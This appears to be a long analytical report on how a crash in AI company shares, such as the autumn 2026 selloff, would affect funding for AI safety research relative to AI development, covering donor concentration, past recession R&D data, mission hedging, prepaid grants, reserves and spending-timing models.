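The model excludes the possibility that AI systems could speed up AI research without more computers. If they can, a crash would delay AI progress less. The researchers tested one of the model's predictions on two families of AI models. Time horizons rose with training compute about as expected, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not consider this evidence decisive.

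### Todd's argument and the replies

In 2024 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published an early essay on what a crash in AI shares would mean for safety research. He estimated about a 15 percent chance that Nvidia's shares would lose more than half their value within a year. The shares nearly fell that far in the selloff of autumn 2026.

Todd expected donors to lose money because many of them held AI shares or assets that tend to fall at the same time. He also expected public opinion to turn, so that people who had warned about powerful AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and new policies would be harder to pass for some years. Cancelled projects and hostile press could then hurt morale. He thought a crash would probably come with slower AI progress and therefore lower risk, but warned that safety research could suffer even without much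 of a slowdown.

One reader thought Todd had underestimated the slowdown, because AI progress depends on rapidly rising investment and a burst bubble might therefore delay AI much more than the dot-com crash delayed the internet. Todd agreed that this would happen if investment fell a long way and stayed down. But past investment had already paid for much of the coming growth in computing power, so he thought a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect. By then, new advances might have attracted new money. The reader changed his mind about how much a crash would reinforce itself.

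Any delay before a crash slows AI progress matters because donors can stop making new grants within weeks, as Open Philanthropy did in 2022. Suppose dangerous systems are three years away and a crash halves both safety work and the pace of AI progress. If progress slows at once, dangerous systems arrive after six years, and safety researchers complete as much work by then as they would have without the crash. If computers already on order keep progress at full speed for two years before it halves, dangerous systems arrive after four years, and safety researchers complete only two thirds as much.

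Todd also conceded that one of his original points had weakened. In 2024 he thought share prices might crash without much effect on investment, because the big technology companies had steady revenue. By the time of his reply, those companies were spending more of their revenue on data centres, and more of the construction seemed to be funded by borrowing.

### Why safety research might lose more

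AI development has more and larger sources of money than safety research. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Without borrowing or drawing on reserves, they could together still have spent $198.6 billion, almost twice what they spent a year earlier. By contrast, more than half of the listed philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one couple.

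The companies kept investing as their shares fell. Alphabet's shares dropped 13 percent after it reported $51.4 billion of capital spending and negative free cash flow, meaning it had spent more than its operations brought in (Subhani 2026, *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*). In the same week, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon signalled that they would keep spending heavily on chips and data centres (Kitson 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*). They may have thought falling behind a competitor was riskier than annoying their shareholders.

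Governments may also protect AI development. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress that winning the global AI competition was essential to American security and prosperity. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the industry to slow down enough to be safe, but the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because of China. A government that accepts these arguments has a stronger reason to support AI companies through a depression than to support an independent laboratory that criticises them.

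Whether the United States would rescue AI companies is uncertain. Semafor's *AI stocks fall on valuation concerns* (2025) reports that in November 2025 an OpenAI executive suggested the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's infrastructure commitments, and a White House adviser rejected AI bailouts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the company did not want such guarantees. But refusing a bailout is easier in a boom than in a crash that threatens the whole economy.

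An American crash would not stop development elsewhere either. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a scenario in which Chinese AI systems become the standard across much of the world after an American bubble bursts. The US government might respond with new export controls on advanced chips. Most large AI safety donors have their money in American companies, so a crash there could hurt safety research worldwide while slowing only part of the world's AI development.

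### Why safety research might lose less

Safety research costs so little that a few rich people can protect its funding. Five technology companies plan to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). They would spend some of that even without AI. The funders on Manifund's list expect to give $1.85 billion to AI safety, or about $2.20 for every $1,000 of this infrastructure spending.

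A donor who loses half their wealth can keep giving the same amount by doubling the share they give away each year. If that share rises from 4 to 8 percent, the money still lasts about 20 years at a 5 percent return after inflation. A donor who expects dangerous systems within ten years might think this a good use of the money, but one who takes the crash as a sign that such systems are further away might cut the grants to make the money last longer.

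No donor can do the same for data centres, which need revenue, loans or new investors. Of the five companies, only Microsoft covered its capital spending with cash from its operations. In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS cites, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the largest AI infrastructure companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies to increase their capital spending. In its own survey, PYMNTS found no large American company that planned to cut its AI budget, but it questioned these customers between May and July, before the selloff.

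Smaller data-centre companies are in more danger because they have borrowed heavily. CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI, and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 had risen to almost 18 percent by 25 November, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. If CoreWeave had to pay a similar rate on new loans, few new data centres would be worth building. The cost of insuring against default also reached a record for Alphabet and Oracle, although lenders considered them far safer.

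Politics could also slow data-centre construction. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30 percent of the US data-centre capacity expected for 2028 at risk, as reported in The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Because AI development depends on growth, losing that much new capacity would hurt it even if existing data centres kept running.

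The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply reduce their investment if revenue disappoints, and that progress would then depend more on better algorithms. One reader of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described a possible feedback loop in which models stop improving quickly, investors withdraw, companies concentrate on cutting costs, and models improve even less. *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, a discussion on the EA Forum, includes the point that a company could know how to build much more powerful AI but be unable to pay for the training.

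Some people doubt that safety funding would fall much. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicts that funding for effective altruism will not dry up if the bubble bursts, though the movement's reputation may suffer. In support of this view, Open Philanthropy increased its grants in 2022, after its assets had lost almost half their value. But the organization, now called Coefficient Giving, spends far more on AI safety than it did then, so it has less room to keep grants steady after a similar loss.

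### Research spending in past recessions

Research budgets fell little in the last deep American recession. Total spending on research and development (R&D) fell by 0.6 percent, from $403 billion in 2008 to $400.5 billion in 2009, while national output fell by 2.5 percent, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows research policy. Business R&D fell by 2.9 percent, from $290.7 billion to $282.4 billion. Higher spending in other sectors offset part of this decline, the National Science Foundation reported. The government helped with a stimulus law that included $21 billion for federal R&D, according to Physics Today's *Recession blurs outlook for corporate research* (2009).

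American foundations gave away about 2 percent less in 2009, a drop similar to the one in business research. This is weak evidence that safety research would do no worse than AI development, because foundations then held far more diversified assets than AI safety donors do now. The comparison with business research also fits data centres poorly, because they are construction projects, and companies usually cut construction more sharply than research in a recession.

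*Public R&D Investment in Economic Crises* (2024) cites several studies which found that most companies cut research in bad times because demand shrinks, cash is short and the future is harder to predict. Governments can compensate by spending more, but in a depression they may lack the money or may favour research that promises jobs or weapons.

The totals also don't show what companies cut. *U.S. Businesses Invest $55 Billion in R&D Directed at New Business Areas* (Anderson 2020) shows that American businesses reported spending $40 billion on R&D for new business areas and product lines in 2008, and about $25 billion a year in the years after the recession began, a fall of more than a third. The government first collected this figure in 2008, so there is no earlier data to show whether $40 billion was normal. But Physics Today reported in May 2009 that some technology companies were abandoning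 long-term projects and had stopped hiring.

A study of about 1,100 large American companies supports the same conclusion. Companies that entered 2008 with more debt relative to their cash and other liquid assets had weaker R&D growth than others in the same industry, according to NBER's *Financial Stress Can Squeeze the 'R' Out of R&D*. A ratio 0.5 higher was associated with 8 percent lower R&D spending. Almost all of the difference was in basic and applied research rather than product development, and most of it came from job cuts.

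The safety teams inside AI companies may be exposed in the same way. A crash could shrink safety and development teams by the same proportion, since they share an employer. If managers under pressure put the next product first, research on risks from future systems would shrink more than development. Managers would be less likely to cut work that makes current models reliable enough to sell, or tests that the law or a large customer requires. The comparison with 2008 is loose, since none of these companies had an AI safety team then.

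### Would a crash help the critics of AI companies?

Some activists would welcome a crash. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that companies short of money would find it harder to resist restrictions, and that journalists would turn on executives they had once admired. The post appeared when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and its author expected the bubble to burst by 2027. The author thinks a crash offers a better opportunity than an AI disaster, because a disaster could kill many people, and the industry would be more powerful by the time one happened.

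The author doesn't expect AI safety organisations to lead such a campaign. Warnings about powerful AI would sound ridiculous just after investors had lost faith in it, and the field has few people who can build alliances with artists, religious groups or families harmed by deepfakes. The author therefore recommends funding a separate movement. A donor who followed this advice after a crash would have even less money left for research.

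Readers of the post replied that AI companies might survive comfortably because Google is rich, Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic, and a larger company would probably buy any developer that failed. People would also keep using AI. One reader pointed out that AI companies can cut their training budgets quickly, while cloud companies would be left with data centres that need years of use to pay for themselves. The glut would make computing power cheap. The author agreed and worried that researchers with cheap computing power and less pressure to release products might discover more efficient kinds of AI. Safety laboratories that still had some money could also rent cheap computing power.

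In *Bubble Politics*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the AI policy writer Leicht expects a crash to hurt safety policy more than AI itself. Leicht argues that companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing power. Advocates of safety policy, however, gained their credibility by predicting that AI would advance faster than most people thought. Politicians could treat a crash as proof that these predictions were wrong, even if the technology was still improving. Leicht advises advocates to keep quiet until interest in the subject returns. That is difficult for an organisation that has to persuade donors to replace a lost grant at the same time.

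The backlash of autumn 2026 fits neither prediction well, because political opposition came before much of the fall in share prices and helped cause it. On 5 November, shares fell partly because investors feared that the election result would slow data-centre construction, and the fall threatened to take more than $2 trillion off the value of the Nasdaq 100. By December, lawmakers in Washington and many states were drafting AI regulations, the Los Angeles Times reported.

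But many of these voters were worried about data centres near their homes, and limits on construction do not fund research. In the formula, the critics can reduce g (the growth of computing power) without increasing s (the amount of safety work that survives). Slower growth would still give safety researchers more time. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, a post about a possible long slump in AI, discusses whether researchers could use that time well if they had lost credibility and influence. It also says that AI companies set out to build human-level AI and would probably keep trying with less money.

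### Who would keep paying in each kind of shock

The balance between safety and development depends on who still has money and what they most want to protect.

| Shock | Who keeps paying for AI development | Who keeps paying for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Technology crash | Large technology companies with other revenue, and governments; start-ups and indebted data-centre companies cut back | Donors with assets outside technology or a willingness to raise their payout rate, and government institutes; company teams shrink with their employers |
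| Short general crash | Almost everyone, perhaps after a pause | Almost everyone, though some new grants come late |
| Depression after a catastrophe | Governments, especially in a war, and a few rich companies if they can get chips and electricity | Governments that see safety as part of national security, and donors who still have money they can use |

In a technology crash, safety research would probably lose funding first. Donors can postpone new grants while companies are still installing chips they ordered a year earlier. If the crash lasted several years, AI development could lose more, because data-centre companies would find it hard to borrow, while committed donors could keep supporting their grantees. A short crash across the whole market, like that of 2020, would probably end before either field had changed much.

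A war could speed up AI development while the rest of the economy shrank. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of a cold war between the United States and China, which would slow economic growth but greatly accelerate research with military uses. Governments might also pay for some safety research, such as work on keeping military systems secure and under control, but might keep the results secret. Independent researchers who wanted to publish a model's weaknesses could lose both their donors and their access to the model.

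A pandemic gives governments less reason to favour AI, but it could raise demand for online services, as it did in 2020, and so help technology companies pay for data centres. Meanwhile, donors to safety research could face urgent appeals from hospitals and vaccine researchers.

Physical damage could instead hurt development more than safety research. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and if a war destroyed them, no amount of government money could replace them quickly. Companies would struggle to train larger models for years, but safety researchers could keep studying existing ones as long as someone paid them.

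## Ways to reduce the exposure, and their costs

Donors, funders and research organisations can all make AI safety research less dependent on the price of a few assets. Every remedy has a drawback, and one that protects against a fall in a single company's shares may not help in a war or after a fraud.

### Selling shares, giving early and binding promises

A donor who owns mostly one company's shares can sell some of them and buy a broad mix of assets. This protects grantees if that company fails, though it helps less in a general crash. The donor gives up any further gains on the shares sold and usually has to pay tax. An American founder whose shares cost almost nothing owes up to 23.8 percent of the proceeds in federal tax, so a $1 billion sale could leave as little as $762 million. If the founder would otherwise have given the shares to charity untaxed, selling at that tax rate leaves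 more for charity only if the shares then do at least 24 percent worse than the new investments.

Giving the shares away first and letting the recipient sell them is much cheaper. A private foundation pays 1.39 percent tax on its investment gains, about $14 million in this example, and a charity that manages donor-advised funds normally pays nothing. The donor can't take the money back, and creditors usually can't either if the donor was solvent when making the gift. But grantees are safe from a crash only once the recipient has sold the shares. The Packard and Starr foundations were exposed because they had kept their founders' shares. Such a gift also doesn't commit the money to AI safety research, since the donor can later recommend grants to another cause.

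Lock-ups can prevent shareholders from selling or donating their shares, and they usually also forbid contracts that would pay out if the share price fell. Many Anthropic shareholders therefore have to wait until spring 2027 to reduce their exposure, and the founders and Tallinn may have to wait until November.

Some founders also keep shares because they want to keep control. American law generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to 20 percent of a company's voting shares, so a founder can't move a controlling stake into a foundation and leave it there. Anthropic's founders can give away nearly all their shares without losing their say in the company, so they have one less reason to delay. Once they are free to sell, a fixed schedule of sales would spare them from guessing when the price has peaked.

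A binding pledge protects grantees if a donor loses interest. Manifund reports that the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems not to have arrived and the promise is no longer on the fund's website. However, a binding pledge also prevents the donor from responding to new evidence about which causes matter most. Anthropic's founders could keep some flexibility by fixing the amount and the dates but leaving the recipients open. They would also have to choose between promising shares, which would leave the charity exposed to a fall in the share price, as Turner's pledge did, and promising dollars, which they might be unable to pay after a deep crash.

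### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means holding assets that gain value when the donor's cause most needs money. For a donor worried about AI, it may mean buying more AI shares rather than selling them.

Roth Tran (2017) argues in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* that some foundations that fight a harmful industry should own more of its shares than an ordinary investor would. If people smoke more, for example, a lung cancer charity with tobacco shares gets richer just as it has more work to do. Foundations in this position usually either refuse to own the industry's shares or ignore the conflict and invest for the best return.

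In her model, a foundation invests its endowment, an event changes both the endowment's value and the amount of harm in the world, and the foundation then spends what it has on reducing the harm. Hedging helps if an extra dollar does more good when there is more harm. For example, a campaign that persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke. An extra dollar also does more good when there is more harm if each further bit of harm is worse than the last, as when a species loses its final patch of habitat.

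The benefit of moving a little money from asset k to asset j is then, for each dollar of endowment:

E[U] × E[rⱼ − rₖ] + (βⱼ − βₖ) × Cov(U, rₘ − r₀) + Cov(U, εⱼ − εₖ)

Here U is the good that an extra dollar does, r is an asset's return, and rₘ − r₀ is the market's return minus that of a safe asset. β measures how strongly an asset moves with the market, and ε is the part of its return that comes from the company's own performance. E is an average over possible futures, and Cov is positive when two things tend to rise together. Investors normally diversify to get rid of ε, but the lung cancer charity wants it because tobacco companies do well when smoking increases.

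The formula can also imply that a charity should avoid shares. Roth Tran gives the example of a charity that trains unemployed people. It needs more money when the economy and the market are doing badly, so it should prefer assets with a low β.

Hillebrandt's *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* applies the idea to other causes, including AI risk. In his worked example, an imaginary climate donor buys fossil fuel shares and earns $35,000 on average instead of $50,000. The donor still buys more years of healthy life, 3,050 rather than 2,750, because most of the money arrives in the hotter of two possible worlds, where Hillebrandt assumes a dollar does ten times as much good.

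The same calculation for AI shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Suppose AI shares will be worth $160 million in a boom and $40 million in a slump, and the two are equally likely. A diversified portfolio will be worth $110 million in either case, which is more than the AI shares' average of $100 million. The table shows the expected good that each portfolio does, in arbitrary units.

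| Good done by $1m in a boom | Good done by $1m in a slump | AI shares | Diversified portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 260 | 220 |
| 3 | 3 | 300 | 330 |
| 1 | 3 | 140 | 220 |

AI shares work as a hedge if a boom brings dangerous systems closer and makes safety work more valuable, as in the top row. At these prices, a dollar has to do at least 1.4 times as much good in a boom as in a slump for the hedge to work. In the middle row, a war or financial crisis cuts share prices but leaves the danger unchanged, and the hedge loses. In the bottom row, money is most useful after a crash, and the hedge does much worse.

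Anthropic's rise on 3 December 2026 fitted the hedge, but Nvidia's fall earlier that autumn came partly from a scandal and an accounting inquiry, which did not make AI safer. Kit Harris, commenting on Hillebrandt's post, wrote that people often can't tell which way an asset will move when donations become more useful, and that most of the challenge may be finding an asset whose price is reliably linked to that usefulness. Another reader pointed out that an AI accident could reveal a growing danger and push AI shares down at the same time.

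Hillebrandt expects the hedge to work best if AI improves gradually. If dangerous systems arrived suddenly, donors might not have time to sell their shares and pay for research. He also repeats a warning that nobody can "short the apocalypse", meaning profit from betting on it.

The hedge is also less useful to the field than to a single donor. In an AI boom, Tallinn, Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation will all have more to give, so another donor's dollar may add little. In a crash they may all give less, and a dollar could keep a team together. That is the bottom row of the table, and it makes AI safety research more like the job-training charity than the lung cancer charity. A small donor may then do more good with assets that hold their value when the big donors' assets fall. In the comments, Hillebrandt recalled that the philosopher Will MacAskill had suggested considering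 a bet against Facebook shares if Open Philanthropy still relied on them. Such a bet can lose more than the donor puts in, so holding fewer technology investments is safer.

Concentration also slows long-term growth. An asset whose returns vary a lot grows more slowly than its average return suggests, because recovering from a 50 percent loss takes a 100 percent gain. Compound growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance. With an average annual return of 7 percent and a standard deviation of 15 percent, $100 million typically grows to about $310 million in 20 years. If the standard deviation is 30 percent instead, it typically grows to about $160 million.

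Critics also object that buying AI shares helps AI companies. Roth Tran found little evidence that small purchases of listed shares change what a company does. She cites a model in which polluting firms switched to cleaner technology only once environmentally minded investors accounted for at least a fifth of all investment in them. But when a young company sells new shares, it receives the money, as Anthropic did from Tallinn, and Hillebrandt warns against hedging in that way. Any donor with a large stake in AI also has a financial reason to oppose limits on it, which is why Coefficient Giving now gives such stakes away.

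Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that her approach was "a specific strategy for specific foundations". In AI safety, it suits a donor who is sure of the cause and expects gradual progress, provided most of the field's other money comes from outside AI companies, which is increasingly not the case.

### Prepaid grants, reserves and emergency funds

If a funder collapses or changes its mind, a laboratory can rely only on money already in its account. Funders can promise far more than they have paid. Manifund cites a September 2026 report that the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million. In October, SFF withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements. It had already paid the same person an earlier grant, but said its donors would not pay the rest of the new one.

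Suppose a laboratory that spends $12 million a year wins a three-year grant to cover all of it. If the funder pays in yearly instalments and collapses after the first, the laboratory runs out of money at the end of that year. Paying the full $36 million at the start would have funded the laboratory for two more years. If the funder earns 5 percent a year on its investments, paying early costs it about $1.8 million in returns. The laboratory can earn some of that itself by holding the unspent money in government bills.

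The greater drawback is that the funder can no longer stop paying for work that has gone badly. It could instead give the later instalments to an independent charity to release when the laboratory meets agreed conditions. This matters most for large grants to new groups. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

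Reserves protect a laboratory against almost any interruption, but they tie up money. If grantees together spend the $1.85 billion that the listed funders expect to give in 2026, six months of reserves would take about $925 million. This is a one-off cost because the money stays available, but it could otherwise fund half a year of the field's research.

A shared emergency fund needs less money than separate reserves. If ten laboratories each needed $6 million to survive six months without their main grant, separate reserves would take $60 million. If each had a 10 percent chance of losing that grant in a given year, and the losses were independent, a shared fund of $18 million would run short in only about 1.3 percent of years. But if all ten relied on Coefficient and it stopped paying, the fund could save only three of them. An emergency fund for AI safety would therefore need money from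 other donors, held in assets that don't fall with technology shares.

### Giving more when markets fall

A donor can provide similar protection by giving more after a crash. This means selling assets at low prices and leaves less for later years if the slump lasts. But the money may buy more, because computing power could be cheaper and AI companies might recruit fewer researchers.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, increased its total giving in 2022 while its assets were falling, but its more recent increases have followed rising asset prices. It attributed its higher spending for 2026 partly to a rise of roughly 50 percent in Good Ventures' available assets since the end of 2023. Its $1 billion for GiveWell, which it called a "one-off surge", was based on expected future giving. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, quotes its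 admission that much of that future money depends on "extremely volatile assets". The post adds that Coefficient had halved its funding bar for global health, from 2,000 to 1,000 times its benchmark.

A funder that lowers its bar in a boom may have to raise it in a crash, when rejected grantees have fewer alternatives. AI safety funders could reduce this risk by promising a minimum yearly amount in dollars and setting aside safe assets to pay it, but they would have to turn down some good proposals in boom years.

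### More donors, companies and governments

New donors add more protection if their wealth comes from different places. Suppose n donors have equally large and equally volatile fortunes, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for unrelated fortunes to 1 for fortunes that move in step. Then:

Volatility of the pool ÷ volatility of one fortune = √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If twelve donors' fortunes are uncorrelated, the value of the pool swings only 29 percent as much as one donor's fortune. If the correlation is 0.7, it swings 85 percent as much, so adding eleven donors does little to reduce the swings.

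Astralis is probably less exposed than most funders. It says it has no dominant donor, and its donors come from several countries. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, which limits outside influence but rules out donations from Anthropic's employees, the most promising source of new money. It aims to give $100 million in grants in 2027, a tenth of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026, so it could not replace Coefficient's funding if that stopped.

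Coefficient is looking for donors who will give more than $250,000 a year. These donors would make its budget less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but they wouldn't help an organization that Coefficient's staff turned down.

The Next Web argues that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate gifts all come from the same few AI companies. An AI crash could reduce all three at once. Corporate gifts also come with conditions. Nvidia has promised computing time, which can't pay salaries, and Mercor's fund excludes start-ups that sell AI training data, which is Mercor's own business. A pooled programme such as the British Alignment Project gives each sponsor less influence. But the project doesn't publish what each sponsor contributes, so outsiders can't tell how much of its money an AI crash would threaten.

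Government money does not depend directly on share prices, and governments can spend more in a recession. A laboratory with one public and one philanthropic grant is therefore better protected than one with two grants from technology donors. The main danger is that a government will cut grants for political reasons, as happened to scientists with NIH grants in 2025. Public programmes can also restrict who may apply. AI Forge takes applications only from American universities, so it offers little to an independent laboratory that loses its main donor.

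### If the decisive years are near

The strongest case against holding money back is that money saved for 2030 may arrive too late to be of any use if dangerous AI systems are two or three years away. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. It also argues that money received today is worth more to an organisation than the same amount in two years, because hiring and planning take time.

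In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate how fast funders should spend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In their model, a funder divides its money each year between safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence build up over time, and the chance that AGI goes well depends on how much of both exists when it arrives. This chance follows an S-shaped curve, so additional work raises it a little at first, then a lot, then a little again.

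The estimated best yearly spending rates ranged from about 5 to 35 percent of capital, while funders were then spending at most 3 percent. If safety was hard, the best rate was highest when AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2030 and lowest when that date was 2050.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the field's money was growing by 20 percent a year and that growth would slow to 8.5 percent over ten years. They named FTX's foundation as a crucial funder 18 days before FTX went bankrupt. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a different model in which the best rate stays at or below 5 percent a year even if AGI comes early, though its author says the model isn't correct.

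Cook and Corlouer's model also gives a reason not to give more after a crash. A funder with a tenth of the $4 billion they assumed should save more, because a little spending on the flat early part of the S-shaped curve hardly changes the outcome. This reasoning is weaker if the crash threatens existing teams, since the money then preserves knowledge the field has already paid for.

A simpler calculation shows when a reserve is worth its cost. Suppose a crash has a 15 percent chance of happening within a year, and that without one, a dollar spent next year does 20 percent less good than a dollar spent now. If a dollar after a crash does m times as much good as a dollar now, holding it back for a year is worthwhile if:

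0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × m > 1

So m has to be more than about 2.1. If a year's delay reduces value by 40 percent, m has to exceed 3.3, and if it reduces value by 5 percent, an m of 1.3 is enough. The first few months of a laboratory's reserves may pass even the strict test, because they can keep a trained team together until another funder decides. A third year of reserves probably fails it if dangerous systems are close.

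Savings can also be useful if funders get a clear warning. Cook and Corlouer modelled a "fire alarm", a period in which funders know that AGI is about to arrive and can spend what they have left. When funders could spend 10 percent of their money in six months, the benefit was 36 percent higher than with no alarm. But in their results the alarm also raised the best spending rate in the earlier years, so it did not favour saving more beforehand.

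The objection that research is too urgent for funders to hold money back applies mainly to reserves and emergency funds. Donors can sell concentrated shares or move them into a donor-advised fund without delaying any research. Prepaid grants get money to laboratories sooner, but a funder with a fixed yearly budget can support fewer groups in the first year.

### After a catastrophe that damages banks and governments

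Most of the remedies would fail in a catastrophe on this scale. Donors can't sell even a well-diversified portfolio if the exchanges are closed, and an emergency fund can't pay anyone from a frozen account. Public research programmes would compete with defence and relief for money. AI shares would be a poor hedge if a war destroyed the factories that make AI chips, because the shares could collapse in price while existing models remained dangerous.

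Prepaid grants would probably hold up best if the laboratory doesn't keep all the money in one place. American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so a laboratory would need 24 banks to insure a $6 million reserve fully. The insurance also depends on a working government. Accounts in several countries and currencies would help against bank closures, capital controls and inflation, but managing them takes staff time that a small group may not have. A laboratory's own computers would still work wherever there was electricity.

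Having donors in several countries, as Astralis does, makes it less likely that one government's rules will stop every payment. This offers less protection against falling prices, since a war can lower share prices in neutral countries too.

Published research does not depend on any donor's solvency. People the field has trained would also keep their skills if a donor failed, though they would need other income until someone could pay them again.
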